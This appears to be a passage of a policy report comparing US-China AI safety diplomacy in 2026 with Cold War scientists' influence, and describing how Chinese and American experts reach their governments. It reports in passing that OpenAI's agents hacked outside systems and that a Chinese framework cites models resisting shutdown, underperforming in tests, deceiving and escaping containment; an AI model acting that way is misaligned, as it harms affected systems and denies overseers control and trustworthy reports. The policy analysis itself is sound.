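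Neither rule appeared in a written statement after the summit, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese version in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) says Xi called for human control but does not mention military decisions. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* finds no specific limits on military systems in the Chinese foreign ministry's account. As of 28 November, neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

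Bessent may have described the conversation accurately, but so far only one government has reported the agreement. Even a clear rule might change little. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations under wartime pressure unless governments define which decisions must stay in human hands. For example, an officer with ten seconds to approve a target may take part in the decision without any real control over it.

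### What the incident channel still lacks

The incident channel is the most concrete result of the summits, but the governments have published few details. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, who asks what counts as an incident and who will staff each end of the line. Different people would need to respond to a stolen model, a computer intrusion and a market crash.

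Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in the same article, raises the harder problem of how one government could assure the other that it had not ordered an attack if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. If agents from an American company broke into a Chinese power company's network, the White House could tell Beijing that nobody had told them to do it, but a government that had planned the attack would say the same.

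Chinese officials would want evidence, and the best evidence would be the company's records of the agents' instructions and reasoning. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack spent six days at OpenAI and still left important questions open, while two governments in a crisis might have only hours.

Scientists could prepare for this by agreeing which records companies should keep and having companies hash the records as they write them. They could also study how an intrusion by stray agents differs from one by state hackers, much as seismologists learned to tell explosions from earthquakes. But state hackers, unlike earthquakes, could deliberately disguise themselves by learning to behave like stray agents.

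### How much came from the experts

In 1958 the Geneva experts recommended 160 to 170 land stations, a number diplomats could hardly have arrived at by themselves. An equally distinctive IDAIS proposal in an official text would be good evidence of influence, but the official texts of 2024 and 2026 do not contain one.

The promise about nuclear weapons matches the early topics of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue. But the United States had already adopted the rule for itself in 2022, and an American official had publicly urged China and Russia to do the same in May 2024. The dialogue may have helped Chinese officials get used to the idea, though a government that wanted the promise could also have asked for it directly.

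Bessent spoke in May of keeping AI models from non-state actors, about a month after the scientists who met in London warned of the same danger. But in the same interview he pointed to a sudden jump in ability with Anthropic's Mythos model, so officials and scientists were probably reacting to the same new models.

For years, experts had called for something like the incident channel. The Oxford signatories wanted governments to track incidents, and the Venice signatories wanted emergency agreements. Godek and Elmgren proposed a standing mechanism for handling incidents in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, but they published it in the month officials were due to meet, so it probably came too late to be the source. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy note in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that American officials announced plans for an incident line before Trump and Xi met.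 Governments have also used hotlines since the Cuban missile crisis, so they did not need AI scientists to suggest one.

Xi's phrase about keeping AI under human control resembles the Shanghai statement, whose Chinese title also calls for human control of advanced AI. But China's ethical norms for AI used almost the same words in 2021. Xue Lan, who later signed three of the IDAIS statements, chaired the committee that wrote the norms. In this case, expert influence seems to have come through a Chinese committee, well before the international dialogue began.

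IDAIS's more demanding requests had much less success. Its members have asked for red lines since 2023 and verification research since 2024, but the summits' published results include neither. The governments adopted ideas already familiar to diplomats and left out those that would require inspections or limit what they could build.

Events and politics explain much of what the two governments did adopt. OpenAI's agents had broken into websites, including an Australian government data portal, so officials could easily imagine a similar incident between the two powers. Kyle Chan of Brookings told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in the American lead gave him more freedom to approve the talks. Both leaders also wanted to preserve a trade truce, and a dialogue on AI gave them something to announce.

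The experts probably helped in less visible ways. They kept meeting during the two-year gap in official talks and gave officials phrases and proposals they could use when the governments wanted to talk again. Organisers tend to describe the benefits modestly. Tsinghua CISS, introducing a podcast with Track II dialogue participants, suggests that keeping channels open may itself reduce risk. This is plausible but hard to test, because nobody can count misunderstandings that were avoided.

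### The sceptics and the organisers

Sceptics doubt that either government will limit itself, whatever its scientists sign. Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely" for the foreseeable future. Bessent said after Shenzhen that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The United States tightened chip controls three days before the summit, and China has used talks on AI to object to such controls. On this view, dialogue makes both governments look responsible while they continue to race.

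Channels can also fail when governments most need them. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. If Beijing believed an AI incident was an attack, its officials might again decline to talk.

Godek and Elmgren draw a more hopeful lesson from past dialogues. They cite the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the US and Chinese navies and air forces have discussed safety at sea, and argue that such talks last when they are regular, keep to a narrow subject and benefit both sides. But a narrow subject evidently does not protect official talks from a wider dispute. China suspended the meetings in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024.

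This is an argument for having scientists meet separately. IDAIS met in difficult years as well as easier ones, and no government had to approve its statements. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) argues that practical cooperation should exist alongside competition. Xiao is deputy director of CISS, so she has an interest in the dialogues continuing, but the nuclear record supports her. American and Soviet scientists worked together in Kazakhstan in 1986 while the Reagan administration opposed a test ban, and their governments later used the contacts.

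The AI dialogues have mostly produced statements rather than measurements like those from the Kazakh project. Chinese and American researchers could produce measurements by testing the same open-weight model, or trying to evade the same chip monitor, and publishing the results together. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. If they name a technical contact on each side and define in writing what counts as an incident, scientists from both countries will at least have an official problem to work on.

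## How Chinese AI scientists reach the state, compared with Soviet academicians

A Chinese scientist's signature on a statement about AI safety matters more if someone in the Chinese government listens to that scientist, and outsiders usually cannot tell whether anyone does. American physicists had the same difficulty with their Soviet colleagues. In 1983 Frank von Hippel and other Americans began discussing arms control with Evgeny Velikhov and Roald Sagdeev, who directed the Soviet Academy's Space Research Institute. In *Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control PART3* (Kurokawa and von Hippel, 2021), von Hippel recalls hoping that these men were influential. He did not learn that they were advising Mikhail Gorbachev until after Gorbachev became leader in 1985.

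### Kurchatov and the bomb

The Soviet Academy of Sciences had a few hundred academicians, who elected new members by secret ballot and kept their rank and a monthly stipend for life. The rank gave them some protection, and the Academy never expelled Sakharov, even after the state exiled him. But rank alone did not get anyone a hearing with Soviet leaders. Scientists who got one had usually worked on something the leaders badly wanted, such as bombs or missiles. Mstislav Keldysh, for example, the mathematician who was the Academy's president from 1961 to 1975, had worked on rockets.

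Igor Kurchatov owed his seat in the Academy of Sciences to the weapons programme. The government put him in charge of its atomic research in 1943, when he was 40. The Academy gave its vacant physics seat to another man that year, so officials arranged a second one for Kurchatov. In January 1946 Stalin met him and told him to work on a grand scale. After the first Soviet nuclear test succeeded in August 1949, few other scientists could match his standing.

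Kurchatov used this standing to warn the leadership about the weapons he had built. In 1954 he and several colleagues drafted an article saying that about a hundred large hydrogen bombs could make the Earth uninhabitable. Their minister sent it to Nikita Khrushchev and other leaders, who did not publish it. Two years later Khrushchev told a party congress that war with the capitalist countries was no longer inevitable. The scientists' warning may have contributed to this, although Khrushchev also had political reasons. In 1958 Kurchatov flew to the Crimea to ask Khrushchev in person not to resume nuclear testing, but Khrushchev refused.

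### What Velikhov won and lost

Velikhov later ran the Kurchatov Institute. In 1989 Physics Today described him as a personal adviser to Gorbachev, a vice-president of the Academy and a member of the new Soviet parliament. He was an expert on nuclear fusion and high-power lasers, and his knowledge of lasers became politically important when both superpowers considered using them to shoot down missiles.

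In *Interview of Yevgeny Velikhov at Kurchatov Institute, Moscow Oct. 14, 1997*, Velikhov told the Canadian peace researcher Metta Spencer that he had begun advising the government on nuclear arms control under Leonid Brezhnev. In the late 1970s the missile designer Vladimir Chelomey proposed a shield of interceptors in space. The government asked Velikhov to examine the plan, he and his colleagues found flaws in it, and work stopped in 1979. In 1983, after Velikhov had talked to Sergei Akhromeev, a senior general, Yuri Andropov announced a halt to Soviet tests of anti-satellite weapons.

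In March 1983 President Reagan called for a defence that would make nuclear missiles obsolete, a plan soon known as Star Wars. Von Hippel (2013) recounts that in the late 1960s American physicists had helped convince senior Soviet colleagues that missile defences would be futile and would speed up the arms race. After Reagan's call, a committee of Soviet scientists under Velikhov wrote to the Federation of American Scientists to ask whether the Americans had changed their minds, and they had not. In 1984 the committee published a report arguing that countermeasures would work better than a matching Soviet shield and cost much less. Gorbachev called missile defence "sheer fantasy" in an interview the following year, and the Soviet Union phased out most of its own programmes over the next two years.

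Velikhov also lost arguments. He told Spencer that officials in the ministries and the Communist Party's Central Committee believed the Americans would build Star Wars whatever the scientists said, and that they pressed this view on Gorbachev. "I was not strong enough to counteract it," he said. He thought CORRTEX, the American method of measuring yields with a cable beside the bomb, was a waste of money, but the Soviet generals agreed to test it.

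Velikhov only narrowly secured even his best-known success, the American seismic stations in Kazakhstan. When the Politburo discussed them in 1986, its members wanted more study, although one senior official had promised Velikhov support beforehand. Velikhov asked Gorbachev afterwards what to do. In von Hippel's account, Velikhov told Gorbachev that it was too late to stop because the Americans had already arrived. In Velikhov's own account, Gorbachev made no final decision and gave him more or less a free hand. In both versions, the project survived because Velikhov could speak to Gorbachev privately after the meeting.

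Most of this account comes from Velikhov himself and from an American friend who worked with him. His report on missile defence for the defence minister was still classified when he spoke to Spencer. Anatoly Cherniaev, an aide to Gorbachev, played down the role of the Academy's institutes in Gorbachev's foreign policy. A Hoover Institution study partly supports Cherniaev, finding that the institutes gave Gorbachev no clearly formulated set of ideas when he took office. Velikhov's influence on particular weapons programmes is easier to believe than a general claim that scientists ended the Cold War.

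### Evangelista's argument

The political scientist Matthew Evangelista concludes in *Unarmed Forces*, which draws on Russian archives and interviews, that networks of scientists and physicians sometimes had a crucial influence on Soviet policy because they brought information and ideas into a closed society. In the 1970s, scholars of international relations had assumed that networks of private citizens would have the least influence on secretive, authoritarian governments, especially over security. Evangelista tried to explain why the Soviet Union was an exception in an earlier chapter, *Transnational relations, domestic structures, and security policy in the USSR and Russia*, first printed in 1995.

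Evangelista's explanation starts from how the Soviet state made decisions. Few people could reach the top leaders, and the rest had no parliament, court or free press through which to influence policy. But when an idea did win over the leaders, they could carry it out quickly because no such institutions could oppose them. Spencer's notes of a 1994 conversation with Evangelista record this view and the change he saw after 1989, when the Communist Party was losing its monopoly of power. In *The paradox of state strength* (Evangelista, 1995), he calls it a paradox that supporters of disarmament became freer to promote their policies but less able to get them adopted.

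Velikhov's time in parliament fits this pattern. He joined hoping to reform the army, but Gorbachev left the committee on the armed forces to other men, and Velikhov told Spencer that his years there were not very fruitful. In the United States, opponents of testing had several ways to influence policy. When the Reagan administration ignored the seismic data from Kazakhstan, opponents could take the data to Congress, although they didn't get a law passed until 1992.

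If policy depends on one leader, the next can undo it. Velikhov's earlier career shows the danger, though Evangelista does not blame a change of leader for the decline after 1989, since Gorbachev was still in office. Velikhov had good relations with Andropov and great hopes in the summer of 1983. Then a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner and Andropov fell ill, and Velikhov had nothing good to say about the next leader, Konstantin Chernenko. Spencer (2025), introducing a memorial discussion in *How They Ended an Arms Race*, nevertheless called Velikhov influential with every leader from Brezhnev to Boris Yeltsin, and even with Vladimir Putin. Tributes tend to be generous, but it seems that Velikhov kept his access under several leaders while his results depended heavily on who was in charge.

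Officials in both countries were inclined to dismiss the scientists as amateurs, but the scientists' personal credibility won them a hearing, according to Abrams's (2001) review of *Unarmed Forces*.

### Chinese routes to the leadership

The most visible route to the state for Chinese AI scientists is the Politburo study session, where an expert lectures the Communist Party's roughly two dozen top leaders. The Politburo has held two sessions on AI. Gao Wen of Peking University spoke at the first, on 31 October 2018, and Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University at the second, on 25 April 2025. Both are members of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, so academy rank still seems to help. Gao also directs Peng Cheng Laboratory, a state laboratory in Shenzhen, and in 2021 he co-authored a paper on the security risks of artificial general intelligence.

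The official reports of these sessions name the lecturer and summarise Xi's remarks, but omit what the lecturer said. Xi said on both occasions that AI must be "safe, reliable and controllable". Gao or Zheng may have persuaded him of this, or party staff may have written the phrase before either man spoke. The reports show that an expert spent an afternoon with the leaders, which is more than outsiders could prove about Velikhov in 1983, but they don't show whether he influenced them.

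Ministries also have committees of experts. In 2019 the science ministry set up one on AI governance, led by Xue Lan, a professor of public policy at Tsinghua University. The committee wrote ethical principles that year and more detailed norms in 2021. The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, brings together company engineers, academics and officials. Other scholars advise through part-time government posts or through internal reports that the public never sees.

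In one publicly documented case, China's internet regulator published strict draft rules on generative AI in April 2023, scholars and companies criticised them, and the final rules that July were considerably looser. The three-month turnaround is about as fast as Evangelista's argument would predict, but both groups wanted looser rules, so it is hard to tell how much the scholars' advice mattered. Evidence of scientific influence would be stronger if experts had persuaded the regulator to tighten a rule that companies wanted to loosen.

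### Five scientists and their access

The table sets out the best-documented connections of five scientists who have spoken publicly about AI risk.

| Scientist | Main post | Known connection to the state | Public view of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | Dean at Tsinghua; member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences | A personal letter from Xi in 2024 | Intelligent enough models will deceive people |
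| Xue Lan | Dean of Schwarzman College, Tsinghua | Chaired the science ministry's committee; counsellor to the State Council (the cabinet) | International agreements on AI are too fragmented |
| Yi Zeng | Professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences | Member of the same committee | Nobody knows how to keep superintelligence safe |
| Zhou Bowen | Director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory | Runs a state-backed laboratory | Safety should advance as fast as capability |
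| Ya-Qin Zhang | Dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research | Foreign member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering | AI could pose unacceptable risks without coordinated action |

Xue has the clearest link to a government text, because his committee wrote the norms that call for human control of AI. He studies public policy and does not build AI models, so his role is more like that of the strategists in the American arms control community than Kurchatov's.

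Yao has the most scientific prestige. He won the Turing Award while at Princeton, moved to China in 2004 and later gave up his American citizenship. In June 2024 Xi wrote to him to mark his twenty years of teaching in China. The letter was about training talented students, though some foreign observers took it as a sign that Xi shared Yao's worries about AI. It isn't evidence that Yao has raised a warning, but it shows that Xi esteems him, which could help if he ever wanted to raise one.

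Zeng has given the starkest warnings. MIRI quotes him telling the UN Security Council in July 2023 that AI carries a risk of human extinction in the short and long term. China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, told the same meeting that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". Zeng and Zhang may have influenced each other, or both may have been repeating ideas already common in Beijing. In April 2026 Zeng and Xue joined the American senator Bernie Sanders for a public discussion of existential risk. This took some confidence, but they were speaking to a foreign audience, not advising the Chinese government.

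Zhou's position is the most like that of a Soviet institute director. In 2024 he and his colleagues proposed the AI-45° Law, under which each gain in AI capability should come with an equal gain in safety, forming a 45-degree line on a graph of the two. This fits the party's formula that development and security should go together. The formula is older than the law, so Zhou probably adapted his argument to official language rather than supplying that language. Applying the law would require a common unit for safety and capability, which nobody has.

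Zhang was president of the search company Baidu before he moved to Tsinghua, and he helped start IDAIS. His connections suggest that officials would speak with him if he contacted them, but no published policy can be traced to him.

An official text may match these scientists' views without their having influenced it. In September 2026 TC260 issued a new safety framework, which MIRI quotes as saying that AI shows a "self-accelerating trend" of recursive self-improvement and that its speed and direction might escape human control. The framework also lists disobedience and deception among the risks of AI models, as Yao had done a year earlier. But it discusses industry reports of models that resisted shutdown, deliberately did badly in tests or broke out of containment, so TC260's experts could have learned about deception from those reports rather than from Yao.

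### The security ministry's think tank

Some of the analysts closest to the Chinese state are not AI scientists. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR) is one of the country's oldest foreign policy think tanks, and foreign specialists have long linked it to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) summarises an essay that CICIR published on 13 May 2026, as Trump arrived in Beijing. The essay warned that losing control of AI could cause nuclear, biological, financial and social crises, and argued that only China and the United States could lead the world towards governing it effectively.

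CICIR drew on the *International AI Safety Report* and cited Anthropic's Mythos model as an example of how quickly AI was advancing. A scientific assessment can therefore reach Chinese security analysts without going through a Chinese AI scientist. This is one of the better arguments for writing such reports, since an intelligence ministry may trust a think tank it knows more than a professor who often travels abroad.

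AI Safety in China cautions that essays like this help to shape the domestic debate but are not government policy. The same caution applies to the views of other policy scholars. In January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for official talks with the United States to resume, and four months later the two governments agreed to resume them. He may have helped to bring about the agreement, or he may have known that the government already favored talks.

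### Safety language as diplomacy

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi said countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He also asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems to keep AI "always under human control". Xiao notes that safety was one of the four main parts of Xi's speech.

Sceptics suspect that such language serves mainly to make China look responsible beside the United States, and they have some evidence. Most of the official statements MIRI has collected came from speeches to foreigners, at the United Nations, Davos or international conferences in Shanghai. An agreement was also signed at the July conference on a new Shanghai-based international organisation that promises to help poorer countries develop AI. Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference*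 (2026) gives the agreed positions in fifteen points. Four are mainly about safety, including one that leading companies should give their models guardrails. Most of the others promote things China wants anyway, such as open-source software, stable supply chains and wider use of AI in industry. Xiao acknowledges that by early September Beijing had not publicly set out a clear agenda for its talks with Washington.

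But Chinese leaders use similar language at home. When Xi listed laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response in Shanghai, he closely followed what he had told the Politburo in April 2025. In July 2024 the party's Central Committee included a system for supervising AI safety in its main reform programme, which it wrote for Chinese officials. An amended cybersecurity law, in force since January 2026, calls for stronger monitoring and assessment of AI risks. Diplomacy cannot easily explain why a government would put these concerns into its own laws and instructions.

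The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so an official who promises *anquan* may be thinking of runaway models, foreign spies or forbidden political content. "Controllable" can likewise mean under human control or under the party's control. TC260's passage on self-improvement is specific enough to rule out the political reading, at least for that document. But the framework is guidance and places little burden on Chinese companies. An order to delay a powerful open-weight model because of its cyber or biological risks would be much better evidence that Chinese leaders will make sacrifices for the safety they talk about.

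### Travel, dissent and knowledge of the newest models

Chinese professors depend on the state for their salaries and institutes, as Soviet academicians did. Chinese professors also have ties to companies, which barely existed in the Soviet economy. Zhang came from Baidu. Tang Jie, a Tsinghua professor who signed one of the IDAIS statements, co-founded Zhipu AI, one of the companies that build China's leading models. These ties give some professors better knowledge of the technology but also create the same conflict of interest that researchers at American companies have.

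Soviet scientists needed the party's permission to talk to foreigners. When Joseph Rotblat, a founder of the Pugwash conferences, proposed a meeting in Geneva in January 1960 to help with technical disagreements at the test-ban talks, the president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences asked the Central Committee whether he could send a delegation. The party's Secretariat discussed the request at a February session, according to archive documents listed by Evangelista. Velikhov often visited Princeton, but most Soviet bomb designers could not have gone.

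Chinese academics have travelled to Oxford, Venice and London for IDAIS. Researchers at companies seem to have less freedom to travel. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Xiao writes that researchers from the two countries have fewer and fewer opportunities to meet, and that they should not have to fear that joining a technical discussion will make future travel harder. She suggests meeting online or in third countries.

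Chinese scientists can warn about human extinction because this does not contradict the leadership, but academics can be punished for openly criticizing the leader. Xu Zhangrun, a law professor at Tsinghua, wrote essays attacking Xi's rule, and in 2020 the police detained him for several days and the university dismissed him. Yao, Xue and Zhang work at the same university. Their agreement with official statements is therefore weak evidence of what they would say if the government changed its position.

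Yao and Zhang departed somewhat from the official line in April 2026, when they signed the London declaration, which called for delaying the release of dangerous models, especially open-weight ones. The official statement from Shanghai three months later called open source a vital path to inclusive AI and did not ask for such delays. The disagreement is mild, but it shows that the two men were not simply repeating government policy.

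Soviet and Chinese advisers differ most in what they know first-hand. Kurchatov directed the bomb programme, and Velikhov knew enough about lasers to find the flaws in his own country's weapons. China's most capable models, however, come from companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. The Shanghai AI Laboratory trains its own models, but most of the five scientists would have to ask a company what its newest system did in training. Xiao calls this an "expertise-authority gap", because companies and universities hold most of the knowledge, while governments have the power to make policy and handle a crisis.

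Company founders have separate access to the leadership. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek spoke at a meeting with Premier Li Qiang in January 2025 and attended Xi's symposium with business leaders a month later. Xiao reports that both Liang and Tang have recently talked in public about artificial general intelligence and the need to test models for safety. Like Kurchatov, Liang has first-hand knowledge of a technology the leaders badly want and a chance to meet them. If he told Xi that a model was too dangerous to release, Xi would have good reason to listen, because the warning would cost Liang's company money. Unlike Kurchatov, though, Liang also has a commercial reason to keep quiet.

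## How AI experts reach the US government

The heads of American AI companies have much the same mix of knowledge, access and commercial interest as Liang Wenfeng. In 2026 they were the most prominent people telling Washington what AI could do. Scientists outside the companies spoke to Congress and the United Nations, but hardly any held a post that let them advise the president.

### The president's science council

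The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) is the modern counterpart of the committee that advised Eisenhower on nuclear testing. Its members are volunteers from outside the federal government who can only make recommendations. When President Trump re-established the council in January 2025, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) promised leading scientists and technologists from industry, universities and government. The 13 people named in the White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors* (2026) came almost entirely from business. The table sorts them by main occupation.

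| Background | Members | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Company executives and founders | Sergey Brin (Google), Safra Catz and Larry Ellison (Oracle), Michael Dell (Dell), Jacob DeWitte (Oklo), Fred Ehrsam (Coinbase), Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Bob Mumgaard (Commonwealth Fusion Systems), Lisa Su (AMD), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta) | 10 |
| Investors | Marc Andreessen, David Friedberg | 2 |
| University scientists | John Martinis | 1 |

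Martinis shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in Physics, but he is not an AI researcher. Some of the executives also have scientific training, including Su, who has a doctorate in electrical engineering. The council can have up to 24 members, so later appointments could change the balance. Its co-chairs are Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and David Sacks, an investor who was the White House's "AI czar" until March 2026.

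During Trump's first term, eight of the council's 15 members were university scientists and only two were chief executives, according to *White House Announces PCAST Members* (Taylor, 2026). The other five ran research or technology at their companies. The shift from these members to chief executives may matter as much as the shortage of professors. A head of research can explain how her team ran a test and what might have distorted the result, while a chief executive usually has to rely on a summary.

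R&D World's *A science council without scientists* quotes Jennifer Jones of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, as saying that nearly every member has "a direct financial stake" in the policies the council advises on. Huang clearly does, because a slowdown in AI training would probably reduce demand for Nvidia's chips. Eisenhower's committee also included people from companies, such as Polaroid, but a test ban would have had little effect on camera sales.

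Trump left Elon Musk and Sam Altman off the council, as Goldman (2026) reported in *Trump taps Zuckerberg, Huang, Ellison for tech advisory council*. Nobody from Anthropic is on it either. Google and Meta are represented on the council, but the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's xAI have to reach the president in other ways.

### Clayton's task force

Kratsios also directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which led the writing of the administration's AI Action Plan and oversees how agencies carry it out, according to the House Science Committee (2026). He has held several senior technology posts in government, including acting head of research at the Pentagon. But he is not an AI researcher, so he depends on others to judge particular models.

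On 4 October 2026 Trump created another body, the Super Intelligence Force, and put Jay Clayton in charge. Clayton is a lawyer who once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission and has been director of national intelligence since August. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three other members: Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

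The group has until about the start of February 2027, 120 days in all, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. Trump said it would contact consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies. He did not mention universities or scientific societies. Clayton may still get better technical information than one would expect from this list, because the intelligence agencies he oversees include the National Security Agency (NSA), which has a role in testing AI models. But scientists outside the government would not be able to check what the NSA told him.

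Clayton had rejected a pause in developing more advanced models four days before his appointment, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. He said the government would promote AI and safety together, as it had once done with aviation. That comparison favours outside experts, perhaps more than he intended, because federal air-crash investigators work for neither the airlines nor the aircraft makers.

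### Congress

Congress hears from a wider range of people. Gary Marcus testified to the Senate in 2023, and METR's president sent it written testimony on the Hugging Face attack in September 2026. The House of Representatives also had its own AI task force, led by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Ted Lieu. Its December 2024 report contained 66 findings and 89 recommendations. The House Science Committee notes that many of these agree with the administration's Action Plan, including calls for more computing power for researchers and better evaluations of AI models.

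Geoffrey Hinton, who co-wrote the September paper asking governments to place auditors inside AI companies, briefed members of Congress in the autumn of 2026. But hearings and briefings do not commit Congress to anything, and Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September.

### The United Nations briefing

The day before Altman and Dario Amodei briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September, President Trump told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*. He said the United States would watch the technology through the Department of Justice, though the government tests AI models elsewhere.

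Amodei made the most specific requests. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that he wanted agreements against using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, better evaluation and verification, and an international system for reporting serious incidents. Altman spoke more generally, saying that companies in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone and that governments would have to cooperate.

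Clément Delangue, co-founder of Hugging Face, asked for more open-source AI. Mint's *AI at UNGA 2026* (2026) reports that his company had used a Chinese model to respond to the attack by OpenAI's agents, because comparable American tools had more restrictions. His experience supports his request, but Hugging Face's business also depends on people sharing open models.

Yoshua Bengio, who spoke as co-chair of the UN's scientific panel, was the only one of the four who did not run or represent a company. He wanted binding international rules. According to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*, he told the Council not to accept the companies' claim that they were trapped in a race, because the race was "the product of choices" they had made.

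Kratsios told the Council that the United States opposed a global regulator. He said countries should develop their own expertise and limit cooperation to sharing best practices. Amodei's request for incident reporting was partly met that week, when the United States and China announced their incident channel. The channel covers only those two countries, and plans for it predated his speech.

### The White House accord

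On 29 September representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is one page long and voluntary. Each company agreed to four layers of control:

- monitoring its models during training and use, and keeping them from hacking other systems
- an internal team to check that this monitoring works
- an outside auditor or evaluator
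- an independent committee of the board to receive the reports and see that problems are fixed

Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the government will not appoint a common auditor or require a particular method of testing. The companies will meet to develop standards themselves. Two companies could meet the accord with tests whose results are not comparable, although Amodei had asked the Security Council for common standards six days earlier.

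The people involved disagreed about what they had achieved. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Sacks credited Trump with getting the companies to accept responsibility for safety. Amodei called the accord only "a start". Its text mentions possible future laws or regulations, so Amodei and Sacks could both find some support in it.

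Trump went further in Shenzhen on 19 November, when he told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", his abbreviation for super intelligence. Opposing globalist regulation would still allow an agreement between Washington and Beijing, but opposing anything that controls SI could rule out almost any limit. In the same speech, reported in News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026), he said AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. China's foreign ministry said he called for cooperation on super intelligence when he met Xi that day, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

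### When executives become technical witnesses

AI executives can become the government's technical witnesses without anyone intending it. Few outsiders see an unreleased model, and confidentiality agreements bind most of the company's staff. An official who wants to know what the model can do therefore has to ask the company, and its chief executive decides how to answer. An official who doubts the answer often cannot get a second opinion, whereas President Carter could get one on the weapons laboratories' advice.

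An honest executive can still leave officials badly informed, because he chooses which findings to pass on. On the day companies signed the accord, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, an official who relied on those executives in the spring would not have learned what worried some of OpenAI's staff.

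Executives also influence which options officials consider. A chief executive is likely to say that his company cannot slow down unless its rivals do, so governments must coordinate them all. He is much less likely to suggest that a government order his company to stop. Bengio's point about choices was useful because the other speakers had little reason to make it.

Commercial interest is hard to correct for because it does not always bias companies' claims in the same direction. A company that wants to avoid regulation has a reason to play down danger. But a company raising money benefits if investors think its models are extremely powerful, and strict rules can burden small competitors more than large ones. Basu notes that Anthropic's leaked prospectus for a stock-market listing described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and also warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".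 That warning is hard to interpret because securities law gives companies a reason to list every serious risk they can think of.

The executives' defenders can argue that nobody outside the companies knows the newest systems as well, and that some executives have asked for limits on themselves. At the Security Council, Altman said the industry must not accept too much risk for AI's benefits. Amodei promised Anthropic would slow down as much as necessary to make each new system safe. Altman also said OpenAI would delay its stock-market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions".

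This is a fair reply, and officials would be foolish to exclude the companies. OpenAI's delayed listing is better evidence of sincerity than the speeches because the delay could cost it money, although it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time. Amodei's promise is harder to assess because Anthropic alone would decide how much slowing down was necessary. If the companies should be heard because of what they know, that is also a reason to hear the researchers who ran the tests, not only the person who employs them.

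### Absent, divided or overruled

Trump's opposition to international rules could mean that expert advice never reached him, that experts contradicted one another, or that he heard the advice and rejected it.

Some advice clearly reached the president's administration. In June he ordered a voluntary system for examining frontier models before release, seemingly because they can carry out cyberattacks, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Officials also took Anthropic's newest models off the market for weeks and had OpenAI limit a release. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from a left-leaning think tank, describes the result as a secret, de facto licensing system. The government is unlikely to have built such a system without hearing about the dangers. But the president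 still largely lacks regular advice from scientists with no company interests to protect.

Disagreement among experts does not seem to be the main obstacle to their influence on the federal government. AI researchers differ widely on the risk of extinction, but some who are far apart on that question agree that audits and public reporting are worthwhile. The government nonetheless left audits voluntary and did not publish its testing framework, which critics have sued to obtain. Illinois, by contrast, will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028.

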